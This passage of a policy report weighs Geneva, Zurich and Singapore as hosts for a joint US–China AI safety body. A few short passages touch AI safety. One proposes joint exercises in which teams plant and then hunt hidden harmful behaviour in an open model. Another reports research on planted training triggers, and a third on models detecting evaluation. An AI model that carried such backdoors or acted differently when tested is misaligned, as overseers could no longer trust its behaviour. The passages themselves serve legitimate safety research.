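China does not appear to have reached the same conclusion as Russia. It sent officials to Geneva for the AI talks of May 2024 and for the tariff talks a year later, both long after the Swiss sanctions began. The state news agency Xinhua reported the neutrality vote without criticizing Swiss policy and quoted Cassis at some length. That is weak evidence of the government's view, but Chinese state media could easily have used the vote to attack the sanctions.

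In June 2024 China stayed away from a conference on peace in Ukraine that Switzerland hosted near Lucerne, but it objected to Russia's absence rather than to the host.

China also has less to complain about. In March 2021 the EU imposed sanctions on four Chinese officials and one organization over the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. China's ambassador in Bern warned publicly in 2022 that matching Swiss sanctions would damage relations, and late that year the Swiss government decided not to impose them. Chinese officials might reasonably see this as proof that Switzerland listens to them, but American officials might think it gave in to Chinese pressure.

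A war over Taiwan would be the main test of Swiss neutrality. The EU would probably consider sanctions on China, and Switzerland would have to decide whether to join them. Had the neutrality initiative passed, Switzerland could have joined only if the UN also imposed sanctions, which China could have vetoed. After the vote, Chinese planners have to assume that Switzerland might sanction China as it did Russia. The law of neutrality would offer China little protection, because it does not forbid economic sanctions.

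### AI institutions and meetings

The ITU, the UN's telecoms agency, is the most important AI organization in Geneva. It started in 1865 to coordinate telegraph lines and now publishes technical standards that governments and companies can choose to adopt. The United States and China both take it seriously. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, became its secretary-general in 2023, succeeding Zhao Houlin of China, who had held the post for eight years. ISO and IEC, which write industry standards, are also in Geneva, and American and Chinese experts sit on their joint AI committee.

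The ITU holds the AI for Good summit each summer with about 50 other UN bodies and the Swiss government. The July 2026 summit drew a record number of visitors, according to Euronews' *AI for Good summit takes place in Geneva* (2026). Its program covered the security of AI agents and methods for testing models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, used the summit to launch an initiative to pool tests and benchmarks for AI models internationally. The launch came closer to the work of a safety lab than nearly all other official events in Geneva, and it suggests that China finds the city useful for technical work as well as diplomacy.

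A new AI for Good Global Commission also met during the summit. It has about 44 members, including heads of state, UN officials and company executives. Tanner and colleagues name seven of the executives, six from American companies and one from Canada's Cohere. American companies are evidently willing to join a Geneva body that has no power over them. The commission's stated priority is to connect the 2.2 billion people who are still offline.

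The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place on July 6 and 7, 2026, at Palexpo, a convention center beside Geneva's airport. All 193 UN member states could take part, along with companies, researchers and campaign groups. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired it. The United States sent no high-ranking official. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke for it about adoption, growth and liberty. Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, spoke for the EU and warned against a race to the bottom.

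The consultations before the talks drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. An agency that needed support from most UN members might therefore have to spend much of its budget on training and access to technology, which would do little to ease American and Chinese worries about each other's models.

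The dialogue also included the first report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel has 40 members, and its chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. According to the report, the length of software tasks that AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. The chairs refused to recommend policies because they thought that would politicize the evidence.

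Geneva is less established as the home of this work than the July meetings might suggest. The second dialogue will be in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not authorized a third. The panel has a three-year mandate, its members work from their own countries, and the UN technology office that supports it is in New York. If the panel ever needed a permanent secretariat, Geneva would have to compete to host it.

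### The 2027 summit

Switzerland will hold the next AI summit in the series that Britain began at Bletchley Park in 2023. It will take place at Palexpo in Geneva on June 21 and 22, 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The organizers' two priorities are using AI to make everyone more prosperous and making its use trustworthy, responsible and safe.

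The government expects the main event to cost about 6 million francs and has said that sponsors will have no influence over the agenda or the outcome (Swiss Federal Council, *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). It chose Fabiola Gianotti, who ran CERN from 2016 to 2025, to lead the preparations. She has rare experience managing a laboratory that many governments own, and she was in charge when CERN's council broke with Russia.

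The Swiss government wants partnerships and initiatives that outlast the summit, but it has not said it wants to found an agency or a lab. Swiss experts seem to have similarly modest hopes. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) reports that participants at a roundtable in spring 2026 broadly agreed that Switzerland's advantage lay in bringing people together and practical governance rather than scale.

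The summits also move every year, and the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, as Swissinfo (2026) reported. Geneva could offer to house a small permanent office to keep the summits' records and follow up on promises. The American government might tolerate this office more easily than a UN body because the host countries, rather than the General Assembly, would control it.

### Proposals for an AI authority

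Proposals for a global AI authority rarely name a host city. In April 2023, Gary Marcus, who had suggested a "CERN for AI", and the researcher Anka Reuel called for a neutral international agency for AI. Peter Kirchschläger, an ethicist at the University of Lucerne, has campaigned for a UN agency modeled on the IAEA. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in June 2023 that he was open to that model.

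His own advisory body then decided in 2024 not to recommend an agency yet. It proposed a scientific panel, a regular dialogue and a small office in the UN secretariat, and member states created the first two the following year. The agency proposals led, in effect, to a two-day conference and a report. They may have advanced the debate, but none produced an organization with inspectors or researchers in Geneva.

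Switzerland has put some money into a more limited project, a network to share computing and AI expertise with researchers in poorer countries. Its foreign ministry and several universities launched the network in January 2024. The network has no authority over anyone, and much of its technical strength is at Swiss universities outside Geneva.

### Shrinking budgets and high costs

The UN is weaker in Geneva than it was a few years ago. The General Assembly approved a regular budget of $3.45 billion for 2026, about 7% less than the year before, and the UN has been short of cash because the United States and other members pay late or not at all. Managers have been cutting posts in Geneva or moving them to cheaper cities. The World Health Organization, which the United States left in January 2026, planned to cut almost a quarter of its staff.

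The Swiss government promised 269 million francs in June 2025 to support Geneva's role as a host. It had earlier lent CERN 35 million francs, interest-free, for a physicists' building that opened in 1996.

Geneva is also one of the most expensive cities in the world, so the UN pays its professional staff more there than in Vienna. The canton's minimum wage is above 24 francs an hour, so even guards and cleaners are expensive to employ. Many international staff live across the border in France, where housing is cheaper.

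A small AI secretariat might benefit from the cuts, since it could take over empty offices and hire experienced administrators who had lost their jobs nearby. Geneva's prices would add little to the costs of a thirty-person secretariat but would matter for a lab with several hundred researchers, although the lab would probably spend less on salaries than on chips.

Geneva's other limit is space. CERN outgrew its original 30 hectares and got permission in 1967 to expand into France, where it opened its newest data center in 2024. A large AI lab in Geneva could end up doing the same, which would put some of its machines under the laws of France, a nuclear-armed member of NATO and the EU.

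### Entry and arrest

Switzerland has admitted scientists and diplomats from hostile countries for generations, including physicists from Dubna in 1960. American and Chinese staff of an organization with a headquarters agreement should have little trouble getting visas. A small contractor's staff, or visiting researchers without immunity, would be less secure.

Unusually, Swiss law bars extradition for offenses against another country's trade or economic policy. In the 1980s Switzerland refused to hand over Marc Rich, a commodities trader whom American prosecutors accused of tax evasion and illegal oil deals with Iran. The same rule might protect a Chinese researcher in Geneva accused only of breaking American chip controls. But prosecutors can often bring fraud charges instead, as they did against Huawei's finance chief. Swiss police do act on American requests in other cases, as in May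 2015, when they arrested seven football officials in Zurich on corruption charges.

### Pressure from Washington and Beijing

The United States is Switzerland's largest single export market, and it has used that leverage aggressively. In August 2025 it imposed a 39% tariff on many Swiss goods, while EU goods faced 15%. In November the two governments agreed to lower the Swiss rate to 15%, and Swiss companies promised to invest $200 billion in the United States. Trump later said he had raised the tariff after a phone call in which the Swiss president, Karin Keller-Sutter, annoyed him.

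If an irritating phone call can affect a US tariff on Switzerland, a dispute over a Chinese scientist's access to a Geneva lab could too. Switzerland has also ordered American F-35 fighter jets, which will need American parts and software for decades. Its banks cannot easily do without dollars. In 2013 Wegelin, the country's oldest bank, pleaded guilty in New York to helping Americans evade taxes and announced that it would close.

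China has less leverage over Switzerland than the United States does, but more than it has over Austria. It is Switzerland's third-largest trading partner, after the EU and the United States, and the two countries have had a free trade agreement since 2014. Because Switzerland is outside the EU, it would also face any Chinese retaliation alone. Both powers could therefore put real pressure on Switzerland, though American pressure would probably be faster and more painful.

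### Spying

In 2023 the Swiss intelligence service estimated that at least a third of the roughly 220 staff at Russia's missions in Geneva and Bern were probably intelligence officers. Swiss prosecutors found spyware on many computers at a Geneva hotel that had hosted nuclear talks with Iran, but closed the case without identifying who installed it.

Chinese negotiators may worry more about the older case of Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged encryption machines to more than a hundred governments. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the company in 1970. Buyers trusted it partly because it was Swiss. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2020 that Swiss intelligence had known about the CIA's role since 1993 and had used that knowledge itself. An AI body in Geneva should therefore choose its own equipment and have American and Chinese experts check it, rather than rely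 on a Swiss supplier's reputation.

CERN is a poor example for security because it publishes its results and admits thousands of visiting researchers. A lab with confidential AI models would need its own site and rules.

### Diplomats and related organizations

Geneva is at least as strong as Vienna here, though in different subjects. About 180 countries have missions in the city, and the large American and Chinese missions deal with trade, telecoms, health and disarmament. Diplomats who negotiate technical standards at the ITU could follow an AI secretariat's work without moving. The IPCC's secretariat, also in Geneva, would be useful to have nearby.

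But Geneva has nothing like the IAEA's corps of inspectors, so an AI inspection agency there would have to recruit inspectors from Vienna or train its own. A secretariat for the American–Chinese dialogue, or for a scientific panel, would fit in more easily and could begin in rented rooms. If the two governments later wanted joint research as well, most of the computer scientists they needed would be in Zurich and Lausanne.

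## Zurich, with ETH and the AI companies' research offices

Most of Zurich's AI researchers work either at ETH Zurich, a federal technical university, or for American companies that recruit its graduates. In March 2019, two of the university's security scholars proposed a neutral international AI laboratory in Switzerland. Switzerland has not built the laboratory, though it has since built a supercomputer, an open language model and a modest research network.

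### The 2019 proposal

Sophie-Charlotte Fischer and Andreas Wenger (2019), of ETH's Center for Security Studies, thought governments had begun to treat AI as a strategic resource and to keep it from their rivals. They feared that a few big players, racing each other, would put immature systems into use and cause accidents. Large companies, above all American and Chinese ones, were also attracting so many of the best researchers that public institutions struggled to compete. But the field was still unusually open. Researchers posted their results online for anyone to use, and many objected when governments tried to limit exchanges. Fischer and Wenger therefore put their hopes in science diplomacy, the use of joint research to improve relations between states, and gave CERN and the International Space Station as examples.

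They proposed a hub for basic AI research. Its scientists would do work good enough to attract the best people in the field, including work on alternatives to deep learning, the method behind today's models. They would also study AI's technical and social risks, advise on norms so that a few powerful countries and companies did not write them alone, and teach master's and doctoral students, who would carry what they learned to other institutions.

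Any state could join. The founders would probably be a "coalition of the willing", but they should come from several regions, or other countries might see the hub as one region's industrial project. Members would contribute according to their means, in money or in kind. In return they would get the results and the use of a research facility that none of them could provide alone. The hub could be independent but report to the UN General Assembly and Security Council, as the IAEA does.

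Fischer and Wenger did not choose a city, but they thought Switzerland would be a credible host because it was neutral, stable, outside the EU and already home to UN bodies. It had also worked to keep military research out of CERN. It had two excellent technical universities, and its standard of living might tempt researchers away from Silicon Valley.

### Which premises still hold

The worry about a race is still justified, and so is the complaint about companies, but that complaint now counts against the proposal. Anthropic offers up to 680,000 francs a year in Zurich, as Benn reported in *Mit diesen Megalöhnen lockt KI-Riese Anthropic in Zürich* (2026). That is more than twice what ETH pays its full professors, and a hub paying public salaries would struggle to be the "appealing laboratory" that Fischer and Wenger wanted.

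The promise of openness has held up worst. In 2019 the leading American companies still published many of their methods, but they now reveal little about how they build their best models. A hub that promised to share all its results could not study those models from the inside.

The shared facility is also a weaker attraction than it looked. European governments built CERN together because none could easily afford its machines alone. But the biggest American AI companies already own far more chips than an international hub is likely to get, and China's largest companies have big clusters too. Middle-sized countries might join for the computing, but the United States and China would need another reason, such as being able to trust each other's safety tests.

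The precedents do not help much with China either. China was never part of the International Space Station, and since 2011 American law has barred NASA from most direct cooperation with Chinese agencies. CERN has since cut ties with Russia.

The strongest parts of the proposal are student training and risk research that does not need secret models, neither of which requires a grand facility.

A more modest Swiss proposal from the same year has done better. In October 2019, *Making Sense of Artificial Intelligence*, by Kohler, Oberholzer and Zahn, urged Switzerland to support a UN scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly created one six years later, though the paper probably had little to do with that decision.

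### What Switzerland built instead

In January 2024, ETH, its sister university EPFL in Lausanne, and the Swiss foreign ministry launched the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) at the World Economic Forum in Davos. ICAIN has no American or Chinese founding members. The other founders are the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS); its Finnish counterpart, CSC; ELLIS, a network of European AI researchers; and Data Science Africa, which trains data scientists across the continent (ETH Zurich, 2024).

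ICAIN aims to give researchers, especially in poorer countries, the computing power, data and expertise they lack. Its pilot projects included better weather prediction for African farming, a smartphone tool for spotting plant diseases early and AI models for humanitarian work, according to CSC's *The International Computation and AI Network*. At a session in July 2025, researchers presented a model they had developed with the International Committee of the Red Cross to answer questions about the laws of war. One of them, Mary-Anne Hartley, described ICAIN as a "CERN for AI", according to Digital Watch's *Democratizing AI* (2025). She meant a decentralized network that shares resources rather than one big laboratory.

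ICAIN does not appear to have published its budget or staff size. Its founders expected to finish setting it up by 2025 and wanted partners to contribute money or help in kind, according to Cyber Valley's *Top supercomputers strengthen UN SDGs and global sustainability*. A Swiss state secretary was still inviting partners in July 2025. By July 2026, the foreign ministry (FDFA) was emphasizing sovereignty more. Its *How Switzerland became a global hub for artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a network that helps governments and researchers run AI systems "on their own terms".

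ICAIN is therefore far from being a safety lab. It has no central research campus and no special access to companies' unreleased models. CSC lists safety among its concerns, but the known projects mostly apply AI to problems such as crop disease. ICAIN's practical experience of sharing public supercomputers across borders might be its most useful contribution to a safety lab.

Switzerland has looked for similar partners elsewhere. IANS's *India, Switzerland look at closer ties on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that Swiss and Indian participants discussed public AI infrastructure in Bengaluru in early December 2026. These partners want more AI than they have, whereas the United States and China have plenty but do not trust each other with it.

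### ETH and its neighbors

ETH opened its AI Center in October 2020 with a core of about 29 professorships, according to ELLIS's *New centre for AI research opens at ETH Zurich* (2020). More than 100 professors are now affiliated with it. The center's head, Andreas Krause, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended the scientific panel. Some research at ETH is already close to what a safety lab would do. For example, Florian Tramèr's group studies how attackers can extract private data from a model or plant hidden triggers during its training.

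Zurich has the third-largest number of AI engineers of any European city and the second-highest density, according to Greater Zurich Area (2026), the region's promotion agency. The agency has an interest in presenting the region favorably, but the presence of large technology companies is consistent with its claim. IBM has had a laboratory just outside the city since the 1950s. Google arrived in 2004 and now employs roughly 5,000 people there, at its largest research and development site outside the United States. Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia also do research in the area.

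In December 2024 Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, who had worked together on computer vision at Google DeepMind, left to start OpenAI's Zurich office. About six months later all three went to Meta, which was recruiting for a new superintelligence team. Beyer denied that they had received signing bonuses of $100 million, a figure then in the news, but Meta was offering exceptional pay. OpenAI still has an office in Zurich.

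Neil Houlsby, also from Google DeepMind, launched Anthropic's office in early 2025. The office is growing quickly. Anthropic plans to rent 2,500 square meters in a former post office in the old town, with room for about 150 people, according to Inside IT's *Anthropic mietet 150 Arbeitsplätze in Zürich* (2026).

Researchers in Zurich can change employers without moving house or taking their children out of school, so a new lab could both hire and lose experienced people quickly. Raiffa's short contracts at Laxenburg worked partly because his recruits had universities to go back to, whereas researchers leaving a Zurich lab might join a company whose models the lab had been testing.

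Krause has observed that a large share of the AI Center's graduates also go to big technology companies, according to Netzwoche's *Big Tech buhlt um die besten KI-Talente der Schweiz* (2026), though nobody has exact numbers. Google gave the center 500,000 francs in 2026 and provided money and mentors for three doctoral researchers. The sum is small for both Google and ETH and does not give Google control over ETH's research, but it helps Google meet the best students before anyone else makes them an offer.

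### Chinese applicants

Chinese researchers face an extra check at ETH. In autumn 2024 the university published security rules for applicants to its master's and doctoral programs. It considers their country of origin, previous university, source of funding and intended field, and rejects people if it sees too great a risk of breaking Swiss sanctions or export control law. Chinese students complained of discrimination, while ETH said it did not exclude anyone on nationality alone. An international lab with a headquarters agreement could choose its own staff. But if it shared doctoral students, professors or computers with ETH, some of its Chinese researchers might have to pass the university's checks while most of its American ones did not.

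### Alps and Apertus

Switzerland's main public AI computer, Alps, is in Lugano, about two hours south of Zurich by train. CSCS, which belongs to ETH, opened it in September 2024. Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance* reports that it has 10,752 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips. EPFL's *Switzerland and AI* describes it as open to researchers "in Switzerland and beyond". Those researchers include climate scientists and physicists, so an AI lab would have to share the computer.

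ETH, EPFL and CSCS used the Alps supercomputer to train Apertus, a language model released in September 2025. The larger of its two versions has 70 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The Swiss team released the parameters and documented the data and every step of the training so that others could repeat it. Many companies that call their models open release only the parameters. The training data included more than 1,000 languages and left out websites whose owners had objected to AI training.

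EPFL expected training Apertus to take about three million chip-hours. That would occupy the whole Alps supercomputer for less than two weeks, so Alps is large enough for serious experiments. But Apertus was well behind the best commercial models when it was released, and the gap has grown since.

A joint team could still do useful work on Apertus in its first year. For example, American researchers could secretly train a harmful habit into a copy of the model, Chinese researchers could try to find it, and then the two groups could swap roles. Neither side would have to reveal a company's secrets, and both could check the model's whole history. But some dangerous abilities may appear only in much stronger models, so this work could miss them.

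Stronger models need newer chips, which are American. Biden's chip rule of January 2025 left Switzerland, like Austria, outside the favored group. CH++, a Swiss group that promotes science and technology, calculated that the country could have bought only about 16,500 of the latest chips between 2025 and 2027, and that its 20 largest companies could easily have used 60% of them. Guy Parmelin, then economics minister, said he did not understand why Switzerland was ranked this way. Trump's government dropped the rule, but Maria Grazia Giuffreda of CSCS had pointed out that lasting restrictions might affect a future upgrade of Alps, for example if the center decided on one for 2028 to 2032. A joint lab would presumably want its own chips by then too.

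Swiss companies and authorities can now also rent time on a new AI supercomputer at Arlesheim, near Basel, without sending their data abroad, according to Netzwoche's *AI-Supercomputer im Baselbiet nimmt Betrieb auf* (2026). Keeping data in Switzerland protects it from some foreign courts and spies, but it doesn't change who supplies the next set of chips.

### How Zurich might look from Beijing

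Chinese officials could reasonably see Zurich as an American AI hub in a neutral country, because most of the companies that make it important to AI are American. The lab's staff would have friends and former colleagues at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and might later work there themselves. They could pass on what they learned about Chinese models in casual conversation. In September 2025 Anthropic also stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they are based, so it might be reluctant to show its models to a lab with Chinese staff, even one nearby.

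AI companies' ties to Switzerland go beyond research offices. Anthropic is building a Swiss network that includes a subsidiary of Swisscom, according to Bilanz's *So will Anthropic die Schweiz erobern* (2026). The Swiss state owns most of Swisscom, the country's main telecoms company. A lab that wanted to reassure China would have to consider its choice of telecoms provider.

There is little public evidence that Beijing sees the city this way. Senior Chinese officials met their American counterparts in Zurich in 2021 and 2023, when Google had already been there for years. Huawei also has a research center in the area, although it is the only Chinese company among the ten that the promotion agency names in *Greater Zurich's AI surge*. Singapore is better balanced, with offices of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and growing investment by China's Tencent, according to Ang (2026).

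China is also interested in Swiss technology. Swissinfo's *China is courting Swiss start-ups for their intellectual property* (2026) reports that Swiss start-ups have received offers of interest-free funding and years of free office space in China. If the Swiss government came to see this as a threat, it might tighten its checks on Chinese researchers, which would give China stronger grounds to object to the host.

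The American companies are still a reason to choose Zurich, because a safety lab needs their cooperation. A company might let the lab's researchers test a model in a locked room at its Zurich office, even if it would never send them a copy. Chinese companies would need an equivalent site. Huawei could perhaps provide one, but the others would have to build theirs. The lab could make departing staff wait a year before joining any AI company. That would ease Chinese worries, but it would deter many of the people the lab most wanted to hire.

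### Outside the European Union's plans

In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said she wanted to repeat CERN's success in AI and announced funding for the EU's gigafactories. A Commission spokeswoman said the plan was normally for EU countries, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*. Andrea Rizzoli, who directs an AI institute in Lugano, told Swissinfo that Swiss access would depend on politics rather than science. He noted that the EU already excludes non-members from some projects in strategic fields such as cybersecurity.

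Swiss relations with the EU have improved since then. The two sides signed an agreement in November 2025 on Swiss participation in the EU's main research program and its digital program. The agreement helps ETH's professors win grants but does not give Switzerland a gigafactory.

The Centre for Future Generations has proposed a European "CERN for AI" with a computing budget of €35 billion over three years. All its researchers would work at one site, and the computers would be housed at one to five others. The lab would be open to "like-minded" countries outside the EU. Max Reddel of the Centre thought Switzerland was still a candidate. China would probably not count as like-minded, and the United States might not either.

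Exclusion would leave Swiss researchers with less money and computing power, but it could help a neutral lab. If Zurich hosted a project meant to strengthen European industry, the United States and China would both have reason to see the city as a competitor's base.

### Zurich, Geneva or both

Jovan Kurbalija, who runs a foundation in Geneva that trains diplomats, associates Zurich with enterprise and Geneva with governance, according to Digital Watch's *How Switzerland can shape AI in 2026*. A joint body could divide its work the same way, with researchers in Zurich and a small office in Geneva to deal with member governments. Direct trains between the two cities take a little under three hours.

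A lab entirely in Geneva would be close to the American and Chinese missions, the ITU and CERN. It could recruit from EPFL, which is less than an hour away, but researchers from ETH, Google or Anthropic would have to move or spend much of the week on trains. Many would decline, since their partners probably work in Zurich too. Geneva makes more sense for a secretariat, which wouldn't need these researchers.

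Putting everything in Zurich would make the lab easier to manage. The director could walk from a budget meeting to a laboratory, and the scientists could explain a test result to members' representatives in person. But Zurich has no permanent missions to international organizations, so governments would have to send people from Geneva or their embassies in Bern, or open new offices. Smaller members might rarely attend.

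The split arrangement fits a safety lab best. It would also keep most visiting diplomats, and the intelligence officers among them, away from the building with the models, although intelligence officers could still travel there. The main risk is that governments would use the Geneva office to argue about the lab without understanding its work. Regularly posting staff between the two offices would help prevent this. The lab would also need a clear rule that diplomats in Geneva could set its budget and broad program but not edit its findings.

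Two Swiss sites would still depend on one government. If Switzerland joined sanctions on China during a war over Taiwan, Chinese staff in both cities could face frozen bank accounts and visa problems. A second site in another country would give more protection. For example, the lab could keep its researchers in Zurich and put some of its chips and a backup of its data in Singapore.

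## Singapore, non-aligned but not neutral in law

With a second site in Singapore, a Swiss lab would no longer depend entirely on one European government. But Singapore has never promised to be neutral. American warships and aircraft use its bases. It also belongs to the Five Power Defence Arrangements, under which Britain, Australia and New Zealand would consult with Malaysia and Singapore if anyone attacked either of them. The United States and China each tolerate Singapore's ties to the other because they find Singapore useful.

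### Bases for one power, trade with the other

Singapore opened diplomatic relations with China in October 1990 and a month later signed an agreement giving American forces access to its bases. In 2019 Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong and President Trump extended the access agreement to 2035. Changi Naval Base has a pier big enough for an aircraft carrier, American surveillance planes fly from the island, and Singapore has ordered 20 F-35 fighter jets. Singapore and the United States are not treaty allies, so neither has to defend the other.

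China has been Singapore's largest trading partner since 2013, and the two have had a free trade agreement since 2009. Singapore recognizes the government in Beijing but sends soldiers to train in Taiwan, under an arrangement from the 1970s that Beijing dislikes.

Singapore's leaders describe this policy as a refusal to choose. Lee admitted in November 2018 that Southeast Asian countries might one day have to choose between the two powers, but hoped it would not be soon. His successor, Lawrence Wong, promotes the country as dependable. Some people call Singapore boring, he told a conference in July 2025, but "we are reliable and we are trusted" (quoted in Ang, 2026, *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore*).

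The policy allows Singapore to take a stand. On February 28, 2022, four days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan told parliament that Singapore would impose its own sanctions. The government banned exports of military goods and many electronics, computer and telecoms products to Russia, and barred financial institutions from dealing with four Russian banks. The UN had not authorized these sanctions, and Singapore had rarely imposed any without UN authorization. Balakrishnan argued that a small country could not accept that a larger country had the right to invade a smaller neighbor. Russia put Singapore on its list of unfriendly countries a week later.

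Beijing could worry about what Singapore would do in a war over Taiwan. Singapore would be very unlikely to sanction China, its largest trading partner, and it does not recognize Taiwan as a state. But it would have to decide whether American ships could keep using Changi during the war. Swiss and Austrian law would settle that question in advance. Singapore's government could declare neutrality in that war or let the ships in, and a Chinese researcher at a local lab would not know which until the war began.

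### Why both powers still meet there

On November 7, 2015, Xi Jinping met Ma Ying-jeou, Taiwan's president, at the Shangri-La Hotel in Singapore. Leaders of the two sides had not met since the Chinese civil war ended in 1949. Xi and Ma called each other "Mr." to avoid acknowledging each other as president, and they split the bill for dinner. Ma had earlier hoped to meet at an APEC summit, but Beijing refused because that might make Taiwan look like a state. Singapore had good relations with both sides and had hosted an earlier round of talks between their representatives in 1993.

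Trump met North Korean leader Kim Jong Un on the Singaporean island of Sentosa on June 12, 2018. North Korea had an embassy in the city, the police could seal off an island, and the government allowed very few street protests. Singapore spent about 16 million Singapore dollars (roughly $12 million) on the event. Kim arrived on a borrowed Air China jet, so China had a small part in the summit.

In both cases, the visitors wanted a competent host that would keep order and stay out of their talks. Legal neutrality played no part in either choice. American and Chinese defense ministers have also met at the Shangri-La Dialogue, a security conference held in Singapore most years, but the two governments have held none of their known official talks on AI there.

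### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore has had more success with AI researchers. On April 26, 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met there to agree on the most important problems for AI safety research. Many were probably already in town for a machine learning conference that week. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, put attendance at that conference at about 8,500 (Teo, 2025, *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*).

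The result was a long list of research priorities, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). A committee of eight wrote the first draft: three members from American universities, two from Tsinghua University in Beijing, two from the Canadian institute Mila and one from Singapore. The participants commented on it, and the organizers revised it over several rounds.

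The list of contributors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. It also included staff from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, but none from China's big AI companies. The only American public official listed appears to be from New York City's technology office.

The document divides the research into three areas:

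1. Risk assessment covers how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. It includes tests for dangerous abilities, and secure facilities where outsiders can examine a model without being able to steal it.
2. Development covers building systems that are safe from the start. Researchers have to specify what a system should do, design it to do that, and verify that it does.
3. Control covers what happens after release, such as monitoring a system, stopping it if it misbehaves, and tracking how AI spreads through society.

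Song and colleagues also identified "areas of mutual interest", where even competitors gain by sharing results. They compared these to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus cooperate on safety. The comparison suits test methods and risk thresholds better than a newly found weakness in a rival's model, which a government might prefer to keep to itself.

Agreeing on a list of problems is easier than sharing models or chips, and the contributors took part as individuals, without committing their employers. Still, the list would save a joint lab months of argument over its first research program. At Laxenburg, Raiffa had to visit his members' capitals to put one together.

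### The 2026 meeting

The organizers held a second meeting in May 2026. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries worked on the new version, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). This time the list of contributors included staff from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei alongside staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. It also included staff from the state research institute that launched the testing initiative in Geneva that July, but no American federal agency was represented.

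The new version adds a fourth area, societal resilience, because so much misuse was getting past the safeguards. This area includes patching software faster and sharing reports of serious incidents. Bengio and colleagues also warn that some models can detect when someone is testing them, and that companies increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, which makes the supervision harder for people to check. A companion report sets out ten principles for AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and keeping the ability to interrupt it.

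The 2026 meeting set a small precedent for a host government running an AI secretariat with a Chinese group and an American one, though neither Washington nor Beijing was formally in charge of it. Seven people ran the secretariat. Four came from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates telecoms and media, two from Concordia AI, a safety organization based in Beijing, and one from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit.

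The research projects that the meeting's participants ranked highest may receive funding. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, Teo (2026) welcomed offers to fund them but named no donors or sums. She also said that Singapore "will not, and cannot" outspend the biggest spenders on AI, and that it may never control the frontier.

### Testing models with other countries

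In 2024 Singapore's government designated a research center at Nanyang Technological University as the country's AI safety institute, a public body that studies and tests AI systems. The institute belongs to an international network that began work in San Francisco that November. The network includes the United States but not China.

Singapore has been one of the network's more active members. It led a joint test with Japan of how safely language models respond in ten languages, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *Singapore Launches New AI Safety Initiatives at the 2025 AI Action Summit* (2025). Each country's testers could check languages that the others did not speak. A later round in 2025 tested whether AI agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud.

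The regulator separately ran a red-teaming exercise, in which participants deliberately try to make a model misbehave. More than 50 people from nine Asia-Pacific countries looked for cultural stereotypes in four models, including Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama, according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*. The institute's website also has the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report*.

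These exercises are good practice for a joint lab. The testers had to agree on the same questions, translate them accurately and score the answers the same way, tedious work that any shared safety test would require. But stereotypes are a much easier subject than cyberattacks or biological weapons, where the questions may be secret. The red-teaming exercise tested four models from Canada, the United States and Singapore, so it did not show whether a Chinese company would submit its model to a tester whose closest partners are American.

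Teo has also announced a program to accredit private AI testers. If the program works, a lab or inspection agency could hire local people who already know how to run an audit.

### Police officers, economists and few ambassadors

INTERPOL, the international police organization based in Lyon, opened a second large site in Singapore in 2015, the Global Complex for Innovation. Computer forensics specialists and analysts work there on cybercrime, and many are on loan from national police forces. The United States and China both belong to INTERPOL.

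An AI inspection agency might copy INTERPOL's rule that a police force can restrict which other countries see the information it puts into INTERPOL's databases. A company or government might then give the agency data on condition that the agency's analysts could use it but the rival government's officials could not.

APEC's secretariat has been in Singapore since 1993. APEC's members are "economies" rather than states, so China and Taiwan can both belong. That wording might be as useful to an AI body as the academies were to IIASA. Singapore also hosts an office that shares reports of piracy at sea and includes the United States and China as members, and a research office whose economists monitor financial risks in China, Japan, South Korea and Southeast Asia.

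Geneva hosts about 40 intergovernmental organizations, many of them headquartered there, and missions from about 180 countries. Singapore has around 70 embassies and high commissions, and most of its international offices are regional branches or small secretariats. Diplomats posted to Singapore deal mainly with its government, whereas many in Geneva spend their careers in negotiations among dozens of countries. Singapore's diplomatic presence could be enough for an AI body limited to the two powers and a few partners, but if the body were open to every UN member, many of them would have no diplomats in the city to represent them.

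### AI companies from both sides

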